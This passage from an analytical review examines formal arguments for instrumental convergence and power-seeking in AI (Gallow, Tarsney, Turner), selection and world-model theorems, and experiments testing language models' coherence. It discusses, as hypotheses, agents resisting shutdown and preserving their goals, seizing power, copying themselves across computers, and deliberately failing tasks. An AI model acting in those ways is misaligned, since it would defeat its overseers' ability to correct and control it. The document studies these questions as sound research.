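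In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow deals with these factors by calculating expected utilities. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that it has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. A "world" in his model is one way that everything might turn out, and Sia's desires assign a number to each world. These numbers are drawn so that every world has the same average value, a value above that average is as likely as one equally far below it, and learning how much Sia values one world reveals nothing about the others.

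Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, provided their expected consequences differ. Sia must prefer a favourite to every other act, so no act is more than 50% likely to be Sia's favourite. This holds however dangerous or sensible the act seems to us.

When there are three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others to be Sia's favourite. Suppose that her values for different worlds are drawn independently from the same bell curve. An act that leads to one world for certain has that world's value. A coin flip between two worlds has the average of their values, which tends to be closer to the middle. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If Sia can choose between one certain act and two coin flips, all leading to different worlds, the certain act is best about 37% of the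 time and each coin flip about 32%. Gallow concludes that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

The bias is weak, and it doesn't obviously favour the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own intelligence may not be able to predict what it will do afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, which is 25% when there are three acts.

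Decisions that unfold over time produce a stronger bias. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, each equally likely to be its favourite, it waits on the first day in four cases out of five. All else being equal, Sia is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later. The MDP theorems about keeping options open have the same basis.

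Gallow's third bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes a and b, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can have whichever prize it values more. If it changes them, it can only have a, and it may also care about having changed. The three possible results are equally likely to be the one it values most, and two of them require keeping its desires, so it keeps them two thirds of the time.

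Gallow considers preserving desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. According to the abstract, abandoning a goal doesn't count as failing to take the means to it. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips takes a pill that makes it want staples instead. Once the pill works, the agent no longer has the goal of making paperclips, so it can't be neglecting that goal.

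Even if the objection is correct about what rationality requires, it may not change the prediction. Sia judges each future by the desires it has now. If it wanted paperclips, it would refuse a pill that would change this desire, because taking the pill would lead to fewer paperclips. It wouldn't need a rule against changing its goals. The objection would matter more for a system that only takes the steps its current goals require and doesn't compare futures.

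### Why Gallow finds the thesis mostly false

Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias towards options that leave more choices for later can work against survival. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger of a revolver with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game has at most three rounds, Sia can take the safe option immediately or follow one of three plans that begin with pulling the trigger. If it is equally likely to adopt any of these four plans, it has a three in four chance of pulling the trigger in the first round.

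Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks, so it would be more willing to seek it. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about Sia's desires. If we know nothing about Sia's desires, we can't assume that Sia minds spending an hour gathering resources less than a person would.

Gallow also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. A bias might make Sia slightly more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, without making extermination probable. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains grains of truth but is "mostly false", and that only empirical work on what future AI systems will want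 can show how dangerous they are.

Much of this depends on Gallow treating the consequences of different acts as different worlds. He argues that we have to allow for this because a real agent might care which act it performed. If Sia likes calculating pi, for example, it might dislike taking time off to seize resources, even if this leads to more digits. The imagined log of every action weakened the MDP theorems in much the same way. The conclusions can change if we instead assume that Sia cares only about some result that several acts could bring about. Suppose that Sia can either bring about any result for certain or choose an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. If it cares only about the result, the uncertain act is never better than the best certain one. But if it also cares how the result came about, it might prefer the uncertain act because it enjoys the suspense.

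### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney thinks Gallow and Thorstad have found real gaps in the case for convergence, but that the idea is partly right. His model is a decision tree, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of final outcomes. At any point in the tree, each plan available to the agent gives it a lottery over the outcomes. The more lotteries it can choose from, the more power it has.

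Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a randomly generated utility function. He requires the probability distribution over utility functions to meet three conditions:

- It is symmetric: swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely. This is the idea behind counting permutations of rewards in MDPs.
- It is regular: it doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance.
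- It is almost surely non-uniform: the agent has zero probability of valuing every outcome equally, since an agent like that wouldn't really have goals.

Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. A type of advantage is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the position with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. In each case, this must be true for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

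He then defines four kinds of power. His first four propositions establish how convergent each of them is.

| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker position, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the weaker position, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries, and more | Weak |
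| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Strict |

An example of inclusion is a choice between one café that sells tea and coffee and another that also sells juice. An agent whose favourite is juice picks the second café, while any other agent can get its favourite at either and picks at random. If each drink is equally likely to be the favourite, the probability that an agent picks the second café is two thirds.

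As an example of interiority, suppose that the weaker position gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third. In the stronger position, the agent can raise any one of them to 40%, which lowers the other two to 30%. Unless it values all three equally, it can do better by raising the probability of its favourite. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might be advantages of this kind, if they help an agent achieve whatever it wants.

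Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but the comparison is weaker. Suppose one position gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first position's lottery into one of the second's. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses the first position, and one that prefers outcome 2 chooses the second. The extra lottery only helps agents that would have chosen the second position without it, so an agent is equally likely to choose either position.

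This tie breaks if the stronger position's options extend beyond the relabelled copy of the weaker position in every direction. Agents that value the weaker position and its copy equally then strictly prefer the stronger position, because it lets them improve on the copy. So do agents that slightly prefer the weaker position to its copy, which makes the stronger position the more likely choice overall.

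Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends at no cost, it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody would predict that superintelligent AI systems will therefore collect them. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary, but points out that they have consequences for what an agent would risk. Suppose the agent in the interiority example values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. The weaker position is then worth 0.5 and the stronger one 0.55, so the agent would accept up to about a 9% chance of the worst outcome to move from the weaker position to the stronger one.

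He also uses inclusion to recover some of Bostrom's goals. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. If it survived, it could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have other options too. Similarly, an agent that gets free information can ignore it, so the information never takes away an option.

Gallow's point about worlds applies to the argument for survival, which assumes that being destroyed and surviving without doing anything lead to the same outcomes. If an agent might care whether it is still running, or if people would treat it differently because it was, then the lottery after its destruction isn't among those it could get by surviving. Tarsney acknowledges that the argument needs "a modicum of idealization" and that real options will rarely, if ever, exactly satisfy the conditions for inclusion or interiority, because most choices close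 off some possibilities while opening others.

### Four outcomes that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney's fifth proposition shows that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will choose. The proof uses two positions that are powerful in different ways.

Suppose that there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can remove one of them and then has an equal chance of getting each of the other three. In the second, it can boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, while the other three have 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Their expected utilities are:

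| Agent | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent removes the one outcome it dislikes, and the hard-to-please agent boosts the one it likes. Reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes doesn't change this, because each agent can choose which outcome to remove or boost. If we expect easily pleased agents, they will almost certainly choose to remove, and if we expect hard-to-please agents, they will almost certainly choose to boost. Both expectations treat the outcomes symmetrically. Neither is regular, but Tarsney shows that regular distributions can come as close to them as we like. So any ranking that puts one position above the other, or treats them as equal, makes the wrong prediction for some distributions.

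Tarsney considers one natural measure of power, which takes the highest probability that an agent can give to each possible set of outcomes and averages these probabilities. In this example, it gives both positions the same power, about 0.65. But a random agent may be almost certain to choose one of them, as we have just seen, so equal power on this measure doesn't mean that the agent is equally likely to choose either.

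More generally, an agent with any utilities over these four outcomes prefers to remove one if its two middle outcomes are together worth more than its best and worst combined. If each utility is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, this happens exactly half the time. Other distributions can give other answers. To predict what an agent will probably do, we need to know something about how it got its goals, which for an AI system means knowing about its training.

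### When nearly everything is within reach

Tarsney argues that this problem matters less for agents that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better than this, whatever its goals. No agent is likely to achieve it, but small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility. If an agent could bring about any one of the four outcomes with a probability of 97%, leaving 1% for each of the others, its expected utility would be 0.97 if it were hard to please and 0.99 if it were easily pleased.

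Whether an agent would take a risk to get that power depends on what it already has. Suppose it can either boost one outcome now or attempt to get absolute power, ending up with its worst outcome if it fails. The hard-to-please agent makes the attempt if its chance of success is above one half, and the easily pleased agent if its chance is above five sixths. If the agents can remove an outcome instead of boosting one, the hard-to-please agent makes the attempt if its chance is above one third. The easily pleased agent never does, because removing an outcome already gives it everything it wants.

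Tarsney acknowledges that near-absolute power tempts most maximizers unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to get it. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about systems with a good chance of taking control than about systems in a world like ours, where many powerful parties limit one another. There, someone who seeks power takes great risks and may have to give up other things they want, such as a quiet private life.

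Tarsney's results also don't cover an agent that dislikes seeking power. If this aversion can be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent. Tarsney suspects that convergence still holds in the weaker senses, because an agent we know nothing about seems no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. But developers can try to train AI systems to dislike seeking power, and they have no comparable reason to train them to like it. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

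Tarsney also allows that an agent can gain power without taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order without taking it from the rest. When people want different things and won't give way, Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one person gets their way only if others can't stop them. He leaves it to future work to prove when this makes disempowering others a convergent goal. In the Bit Universe, the conflict comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's assumption that once the agent has burned a bit, nobody else can use it.

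## Selection theorems

Given Tarsney's fifth proposition, we need to know how an agent got its goals. Selection theorems start from the process that produces agents. If training, evolution or competition selects agents that perform well across many tasks, those agents should have whatever structure good performance requires.

### Wentworth's programme

John Wentworth proposed a systematic search for such theorems in *Selection Theorems* (2021). He wanted to know what kind of thing an agent's goals and beliefs are. In coherence theorems, utility attaches to the outcomes of bets, while AI researchers often attach it to states of the world or to whole histories. People seem to care about things they infer but can't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. Wentworth suggested asking which kind of goal natural selection, machine learning or economic profit would favour, and then proving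 the answer. He thought safety researchers needed this because they don't know what to look for when they search a trained network for goals its developers didn't intend.

A selection theorem may only describe the best strategies, leaving a separate argument to explain why some process would find them. Wentworth reads the coherence theorems this way in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, where he writes that they typically show that a strategy that doesn't fit expected utility maximization is strictly dominated by another. (Thornley's objection about completeness applies to this claim too.) To predict that selection will produce a maximizer, we also have to assume that the dominating strategy is among those the process could produce, and that the process can find it. A training method that improves a network in small steps might never find a better strategy if every small step towards it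 makes performance worse.

Wentworth also thinks that existing coherence theorems fail for real agents, especially humans, mainly because of serious problems in their implicit assumptions. Many need something like money, which the agent can trade for anything else. Many also assume that the agent has no internal state, meaning nothing inside it that changes and affects its choices. An animal that gives up food for water in the morning and water for food at night seems to have circular preferences if we ignore how thirsty it is. The theorems fit financial markets best, but even a market has internal state, which can make it behave like a committee of maximizers instead of a single one.

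The Kelly criterion is a simpler example of a selection theorem. Suppose that traders can repeatedly bet any share of their wealth at even odds on an event with a 60% chance. A trader who wants the highest expected wealth bets everything each time, because each bet then multiplies expected wealth by 1.2. After 20 bets, this trader has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having any money left. A trader who bets a fifth of their wealth each time maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and in the long run grows about 2% richer per bet. After enough bets, traders like the second one will own nearly all the money. The theorem predicts which traders will be left, whatever their reasons for betting as they do, but it doesn't give them a reason to want logarithmic wealth.

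Wentworth doesn't count Turner's theorems about power as selection theorems, because they describe optimal policies for most goals without deriving what an agent is like. He suggests they might still help, since a resource that is useful for most goals could play the role of money in a coherence theorem.

A common weakness of abstract safety research is that its concepts may not describe the AI systems people build, and one reviewer thought Wentworth had avoided it. Another noted a couple of years later that there had been little further work on selection theorems. The most detailed results since then concern world models, an agent's predictions about how its actions will change its surroundings.

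The good regulator theorem of 1970 establishes, under strong assumptions, only that the best controller picks a definite action in each state, which even a thermostat stuck on "off" does. It was presented as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Wentworth proved a stronger version in which an agent has to compress what it has observed into a small memory before facing a sufficiently flexible range of tasks. The best memory then holds exactly the probabilities that the observations justify. This result describes an optimal agent, so it doesn't establish what an agent that is merely good at its tasks must know.

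### What a general agent has to be able to do

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result about agents that perform well but not necessarily optimally. Their environment is an MDP without rewards, so a world model has to capture the probability of moving from one state to another after each action.

Each goal is made up of simple steps. In each step, the agent has to reach one of a given set of states, or take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next moment, or eventually. Steps can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and a goal can offer a choice between several sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or do the same with the rooms in the other order. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence,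 so this goal has a depth of 3.

An agent here is a rule that chooses an action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. Richens and colleagues measure regret by comparing the agent's chance of achieving the goal with the best possible chance. If the maximum failure rate δ is 0.25, and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard for every goal up to some depth. It doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences or to be built or trained in a particular way.

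The environment has to meet stricter conditions. It must have finitely many states and probabilities that don't change over time, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in and get from any state to any other.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's behaviour. Suppose a robot works in a workshop with a lever that makes a machine drop a part into a tray 70% of the time. The robot has never told anyone this number. We ask it to pull the lever 100 times in total and give it two ways to succeed:

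- Step left first, and then get at most k parts.
- Step right first, and then get more than k parts.

The robot can always get back to the lever, and nothing it does between pulls changes the machine's odds. So its best chance of success on each side is the chance that 100 independent pulls produce that many parts.

| k | Chance of at most k parts | Chance of more than k parts | Better first step |
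|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 98% | Right |
| 69 | 45% | 55% | Right |
| 70 | 54% | 46% | Left |
| 80 | 99% | 1% | Left |

As we raise k from a small value, an optimal robot steps right until k reaches 70 and then steps left. We subtract one half from this switching point and divide by the 100 pulls, which gives an estimate of 0.695 for the true value of 0.7. We only need to see the robot's first step, so it never has to pull the lever. We also don't have to ask about every k, since seven questions are enough if each one halves the remaining range.

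If we repeat this for every state, action and next state, we recover the whole model. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations.

An imperfect robot may choose the worse side when the two are close. Suppose its chance of success is always at least half the best possible. It could then step left at k = 68, where left gives it a 37% chance of success and right gives it 63%, but not at k = 67, where the chances are 29% and 71%. It also can't keep stepping right beyond k = 71. The switching point must be between 68 and 72, which puts our estimate between 0.675 and 0.715. So even an agent with only half the best possible chance of success has to get this probability nearly right.

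For a transition with probability p, and goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each pull counts as two steps, one to reach and pull the lever and one for the result, and the first step left or right adds one more. The lever goal therefore has a depth of 201. For an optimal agent, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.046, which is much larger than the actual error in our example because the guarantee has to cover every case. With 400 pulls, four times as many, the guarantee halves to 0.023. For any failure rate below 100%, an agent that can meet the standard on long enough goals must have an arbitrarily accurate model.

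The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the lever had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire, a robot asked about 100 pulls would bet on no fires, because the chance of getting through them all without one is about 90%. It would make the same bet for any probability below about 0.7%, including zero. An agent can therefore be competent at tasks of this length without knowing that a rare disaster is possible.

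### Short-sighted agents

The formula guarantees nothing when the depth is 1. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem to find out whether another method could do better. It covers agents that care only about the state immediately after their next action and always pick the best action for reaching it. The theorem shows that no procedure can extract even partial information about any single transition probability from such an agent's choices.

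Suppose one button produces coffee 70% of the time and another 20% of the time. An agent that wants coffee now will press the first button, and would do the same if the probabilities were 30% and 20%, or 99% and 98%. It needs to know which button is better, but not how good either is. The lever test works because its goals require the agent to compare the odds of different totals, and those odds depend on the exact probability.

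This exception matters for the coherence argument because many representation theorems concern single choices of this kind. These theorems recover beliefs and utilities that fit the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent has learned anything about the buttons. The lever test instead recovers the machine's real odds, because the agent has to succeed in the real workshop.

Richens and colleagues also give a version of the theorem about what the agent believes. If we assume only that the agent does well by its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model. For example, a robot that mistakenly believes the lever works half the time would switch at k = 50, and we would recover that belief.

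### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and queried them with goals of different depths. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at a depth of 10 and 0.031 at a depth of 200. It stayed at 0.031 up to a depth of 600, probably because the agent's own mistakes accounted for most of the remaining error.

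All of these agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure worked anyway because they did well on average, which is encouraging for using it on real systems. But the agents already contained an explicit world model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't show that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

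The theorem covers agents of any design, but it shows that they "contain" a world model only in a limited sense. A huge table could list the right first step for every goal and every history. Someone could run the lever test on this table and recover the probability of 0.7, although the table does no predicting. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. No real system could store such a table for a complicated world, so a capable system presumably computes its answers from something more compact. That assumption seems reasonable, but it isn't part of the proof.

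Developers also don't train agents to get at most 70 parts out of 100. For each probability, the proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of these odd either-or goals, which Richens and colleagues describe as simple navigation tasks. They think many other sets of tasks would also work, but haven't worked out which. Until someone does, we can't directly use a system's performance on ordinary work to guarantee anything about its world model.

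### Predictions as bets

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the assumptions further. The agents may randomize their choices, and they only need to do well on average across a set of tests, which is closer to how developers evaluate real systems.

His method turns each prediction into a bet. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. An agent that always bets on it wins 70% of the time. If it bets against the event one time in ten, it wins 66% of the time, and its regret is 1 − 0.66/0.70, or about 5.7%. In general, if the event's probability is a distance m from one half, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, then

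regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

With m = 0.2 and w = 0.1, this again gives about 5.7%. We can use the equation in reverse to calculate from an agent's regret how often it bets wrongly. This calculation is informative only when the odds clearly favor one side, because an agent that always bets against an event with a 51% chance has a regret of only 4%.

Nayebi uses this to prove a version of the world-model theorem for fully observed environments. He adds up the agent's probability of choosing "more than k" over all values of k, instead of looking for a single switching point. The bound on the average error in the recovered model has two main parts. One shrinks as the number of tries grows, as in the earlier theorem. The other is at least as large as the average regret and doesn't shrink. An agent that performs perfectly on 95% of the tests and fails the rest has an average regret of 5%, but it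 may know nothing about the part of the world that those failures concern, however long the tests are. Richens and colleagues' theorem rules out such an agent by assumption.

The recovered model also doesn't capture everything about cause and effect. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides whether a lamp lights up. In one world, pressing a button does nothing. In another, it reverses the coin's effect on the lamp. In both worlds, the lamp lights up half the time whether or not anyone presses the button, so an agent can have a perfect model of the odds without knowing which world it is in. If the lamp lit up when nobody pressed the button, the agent can't tell whether it would have lit up had someone pressed it. Nayebi proves that performance on his tests doesn't in general settle such questions.

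### Memory

Real agents rarely see the whole state of the world. Wentworth notes in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that agents with a partial view might, for example, store information in the state for later. Richens and colleagues left this case open. Nayebi says that a 2026 extension of their work by Santiago Cifuentes covers partial observation only if the agent can fully observe its goals.

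Each of Nayebi's tests for this case specifies a series of actions and an event the agent might observe as a result. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, and then the actions take place. He proves that an agent with low average regret rarely bets the wrong way when one outcome is clearly more likely. The bets alone show only whether the agent's prediction is above or below 50%, since an agent bets the same way at 60% as at 90%.

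Nayebi recovers the actual probability by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If there are ten tickets, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an agent that knows the event has a 70% chance prefers the event to the first seven tickets, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. For an agent with no regret, ten tickets keep the typical error to at most 0.05, and more tickets reduce it.

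His theorem about memory has a short proof. Suppose a robot is looking at a closed cupboard. In one history, it saw someone put the keys inside, so it has a 90% chance of finding them if it opens the door. In the other, it saw someone take them out, and the chance is 10%. The cupboard looks the same in both histories. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish between them, it has to bet the same way in both. If it always bets on finding the keys, it has no regret in the first history and a regret of 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 89%, in the second, for an average of 44%. Betting at random doesn't help, because avoiding wrong bets in one history means making just as many in the other.

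If a tenth of an evaluation consists of cases like this that the agent's memory doesn't distinguish, its average regret must be at least 4.4%. An agent that does better has to remember more. This is a stronger result about internal structure than the one about world models, because it concerns what the agent keeps in memory, not only what someone could work out from its choices.

### Modularity

Nayebi extends the memory theorem to tests that come in separate blocks, such as questions about keys and questions about routes. He proves that an agent with very low regret must remember the distinctions that each block requires, and calls this informational modularity. The name is stronger than the result, because a memory without a separate part for each block could still hold all the necessary information.

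The guarantee also depends on how common each block is. Suppose an agent has an average regret of 1%, and one of the two outcomes of every relevant test has a 90% probability. If a block makes up half of the evaluation, the agent's memory can confuse the relevant histories in at most 4.5% of that block's tests. If the block makes up only 1% of the evaluation, the theorem gives no limit.

In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth had suggested a different reason to expect modularity. As Charlie Steiner summarized it in a comment, modules hide some of a system's workings, so changes to the system have smoother effects. Steiner replied that evolution seems to have favoured modular bodies for the opposite reason, that modules let a small mutation make a large change, such as an extra body segment, that isn't automatically harmful. They disagree about how a particular selection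 process works, which theorems about regret don't describe.

Nayebi also applies the memory theorem to agents for which the right bet depends on their circumstances. A robot with a low battery might need to predict different results from the same actions than one with a full battery, even if both see the same room. The agent then has to keep track of which situation it is in. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to some functions of emotion, but says he isn't making a claim about feelings. A single bit that records whether the battery is low would satisfy the theorem, so the comparison seems to suggest more than the theorem shows.

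### Models without goals

These theorems support one part of the informal case for AI risk. Bales suggested assuming that the beliefs of advanced systems will roughly match the evidence, and the results from Richens and colleagues and from Nayebi give that assumption some formal support. A system that can carry out long tasks of the right kind must have accurate information about how its actions affect the world, and if it can't see everything, it must remember what matters. This structure is more than a redescription of the system's behaviour, unlike the twitching robot's utility function.

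But both sets of theorems treat the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with planning, which derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from behaviour and a world model. Their own procedure derives the world model from behaviour and a goal, so we can interpret the agent's first step left or right only if we know which goal we gave it.

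The theorems only concern what an agent does with the goals it receives. Suppose two robots are equally good at every goal up to a depth of 201, but when nobody has given them a goal, one waits at its charger and the other copies itself onto every computer it can reach. Both pass the lever test in the same way, and both must have accurate world models, so the theorems don't distinguish between them. They also allow for an agent that has a goal of its own but follows its instructions nearly all the time. If its permitted failure rate is 5%, it can deliberately fail some tasks, and the theorems don't restrict what it does with goals deeper than those they cover.

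The theorems require an agent to pursue a goal for as long as the task lasts, which may be hundreds of steps. This fits MIRI's claim that solving long problems is much the same as goal-oriented behaviour. They don't show that the agent keeps any goal once the task is over. Some proponents of the informal arguments claim that success selects for something like wanting, but supporting this would take a theorem that derives the agent's goals instead of assuming them. The Kelly criterion comes closest, since it predicts how surviving traders will value wealth. It can do so because wealth determines who survives in that model, and it describes how the traders bet, not what else they might care about.

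The fully observed theorems also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover the robot at the desk, which can't leave the off state. The arguments about power depend mainly on the agent being able to lose options permanently, which can't happen under this assumption. If γ is close to 1, every state then has almost the same POWER, and the agent gains almost nothing by resisting shutdown. We therefore can't simply combine these theorems with Turner's to conclude that a capable agent will both understand the world and try to control it.

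Richens and colleagues also conclude that if an agent needs an accurate model to do well at long tasks, it can't be reliably good at them where such a model can't be learned. This weakens the case for the more alarming forecasts, because taking power from people would presumably require predicting how many people and institutions would respond. But the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to learn to predict those responses, and an agent willing to take risks might try to take power without a reliable plan.

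Shah, who had argued that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, supported Wentworth's programme. He didn't expect anyone to prove that an agent's intelligence alone leads to catastrophe, but he thought theorems with realistic assumptions could give a better picture of how AI systems will behave. So far, the theorems have shown what information about the world capable systems must have, but not what goals they will have.

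## Tests of coherence and power-seeking in trained models

Experiments can check whether trained systems meet a theorem's assumptions and whether they behave as its conclusion predicts, though they cannot refute the proof itself. Researchers have tried both checks, mostly with language models, because it is easy to ask them thousands of questions. Most of the studies record a system's choices between described options, and fewer record its actions.

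### Testing the axioms one by one

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models against each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Across families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered straight away.

In the transitivity test, each model compared every pair of options in sets of three. One set contained telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death. A model passes unless its choices form a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Only two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so a model that picked at random would pass three quarters of the time.

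In the continuity test, models chose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, as p rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A model passed if it switched from the sure $20 to the gamble only once. An agent that refuses any gamble with the slightest risk of a worse result would take the $20 up to 95% and the gamble at 100%, so it would pass, even though continuity rules out exactly those refusals. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026), a paper on how to test AI systems for rationality, cites these results and points out that continuity conditions rule nothing out when the number of options is finite.

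The prompts for continuity and independence also told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model that follows instructions and multiplies correctly will pass, so these scores are evidence that a model can act as an expected utility maximizer when given a goal, but little evidence of what it prefers on its own. When Tak and colleagues asked a small model whether it preferred $20 or $30, without telling it to maximize its gain, it reasoned that an AI has no preferences and should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

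Andrews suggests testing models without giving them a goal. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys five oranges, though it could have bought five apples for $5. When the prices are reversed, it buys five apples, though it could have bought five oranges for $5. Each purchase implies that it prefers that bundle to the other, so no utility function that values more fruit fits both. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases fits some such utility function if and only if it contains no contradictions of this kind, including those that involve longer chains of purchases.

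A common score for these tests measures how much the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The fruit buyer scores 0.5, and a buyer without contradictions scores 1. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in an earlier experiment, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But the experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so contradictions had little chance to appear. We can't infer a model's goal even from a perfect score, because many utility functions fit the same finite set of purchases. Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible utility function.

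### Agents trained to have preferential gaps

The usual tests of completeness do little to detect preferential gaps, the violations that matter most for the coherence argument. Tak and colleagues record a violation if a model declines to decide, or if its answer changes when the two options swap places. A model with a preferential gap would still pass if it always happened to pick the same option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered. A model that always answers "A" or "B" gets a perfect score, even if it has preferential gaps.

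A better test is to improve one of the options slightly. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained agents that we can test this way. The agents collect coins and can press a button to make their game last longer.

Each agent played games in series. Its reward for a game depended on how many coins it collected, and was reduced if it had already chosen that length of game too often in the series and increased if it had chosen it too rarely. An agent that can't remember the earlier games does best by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as many coins as it can in each. Thornley and colleagues measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choices of length, which is 1 if it picks two lengths equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. An agent that picked the long game 90% of the time would score about 0.47.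 The researchers found that their agents learned to be both neutral and good at collecting coins.

If such an agent were indifferent to length and only wanted coins, it would always choose the length that offered more. Choosing at random despite the difference therefore looks like a gap in its preferences. But random choice earned the most reward over a whole series, so an observer could also say that the agent has a complete ranking of ways to play the series and picks the best.

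The experiment is evidence that training doesn't have to close a gap if developers reward the agent for keeping it. It doesn't test Petersen's theorem about avoiding exploitation, because the agents never faced a sequence of trades that could have left them worse off. It also doesn't show whether the pattern would survive later training on tasks where longer games earn more.

### A utility function fitted to stated choices

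In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that coherence emerges without anyone training for it. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to estimate, for each pair, the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

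Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function that treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve. If two outcomes have curves with averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the function predicts that the model will choose the first about 84% of the time. They fitted the curves to the model's choices between some pairs of outcomes and predicted its choices between the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Circular preferences were also rarer in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, against 25% for random answers.

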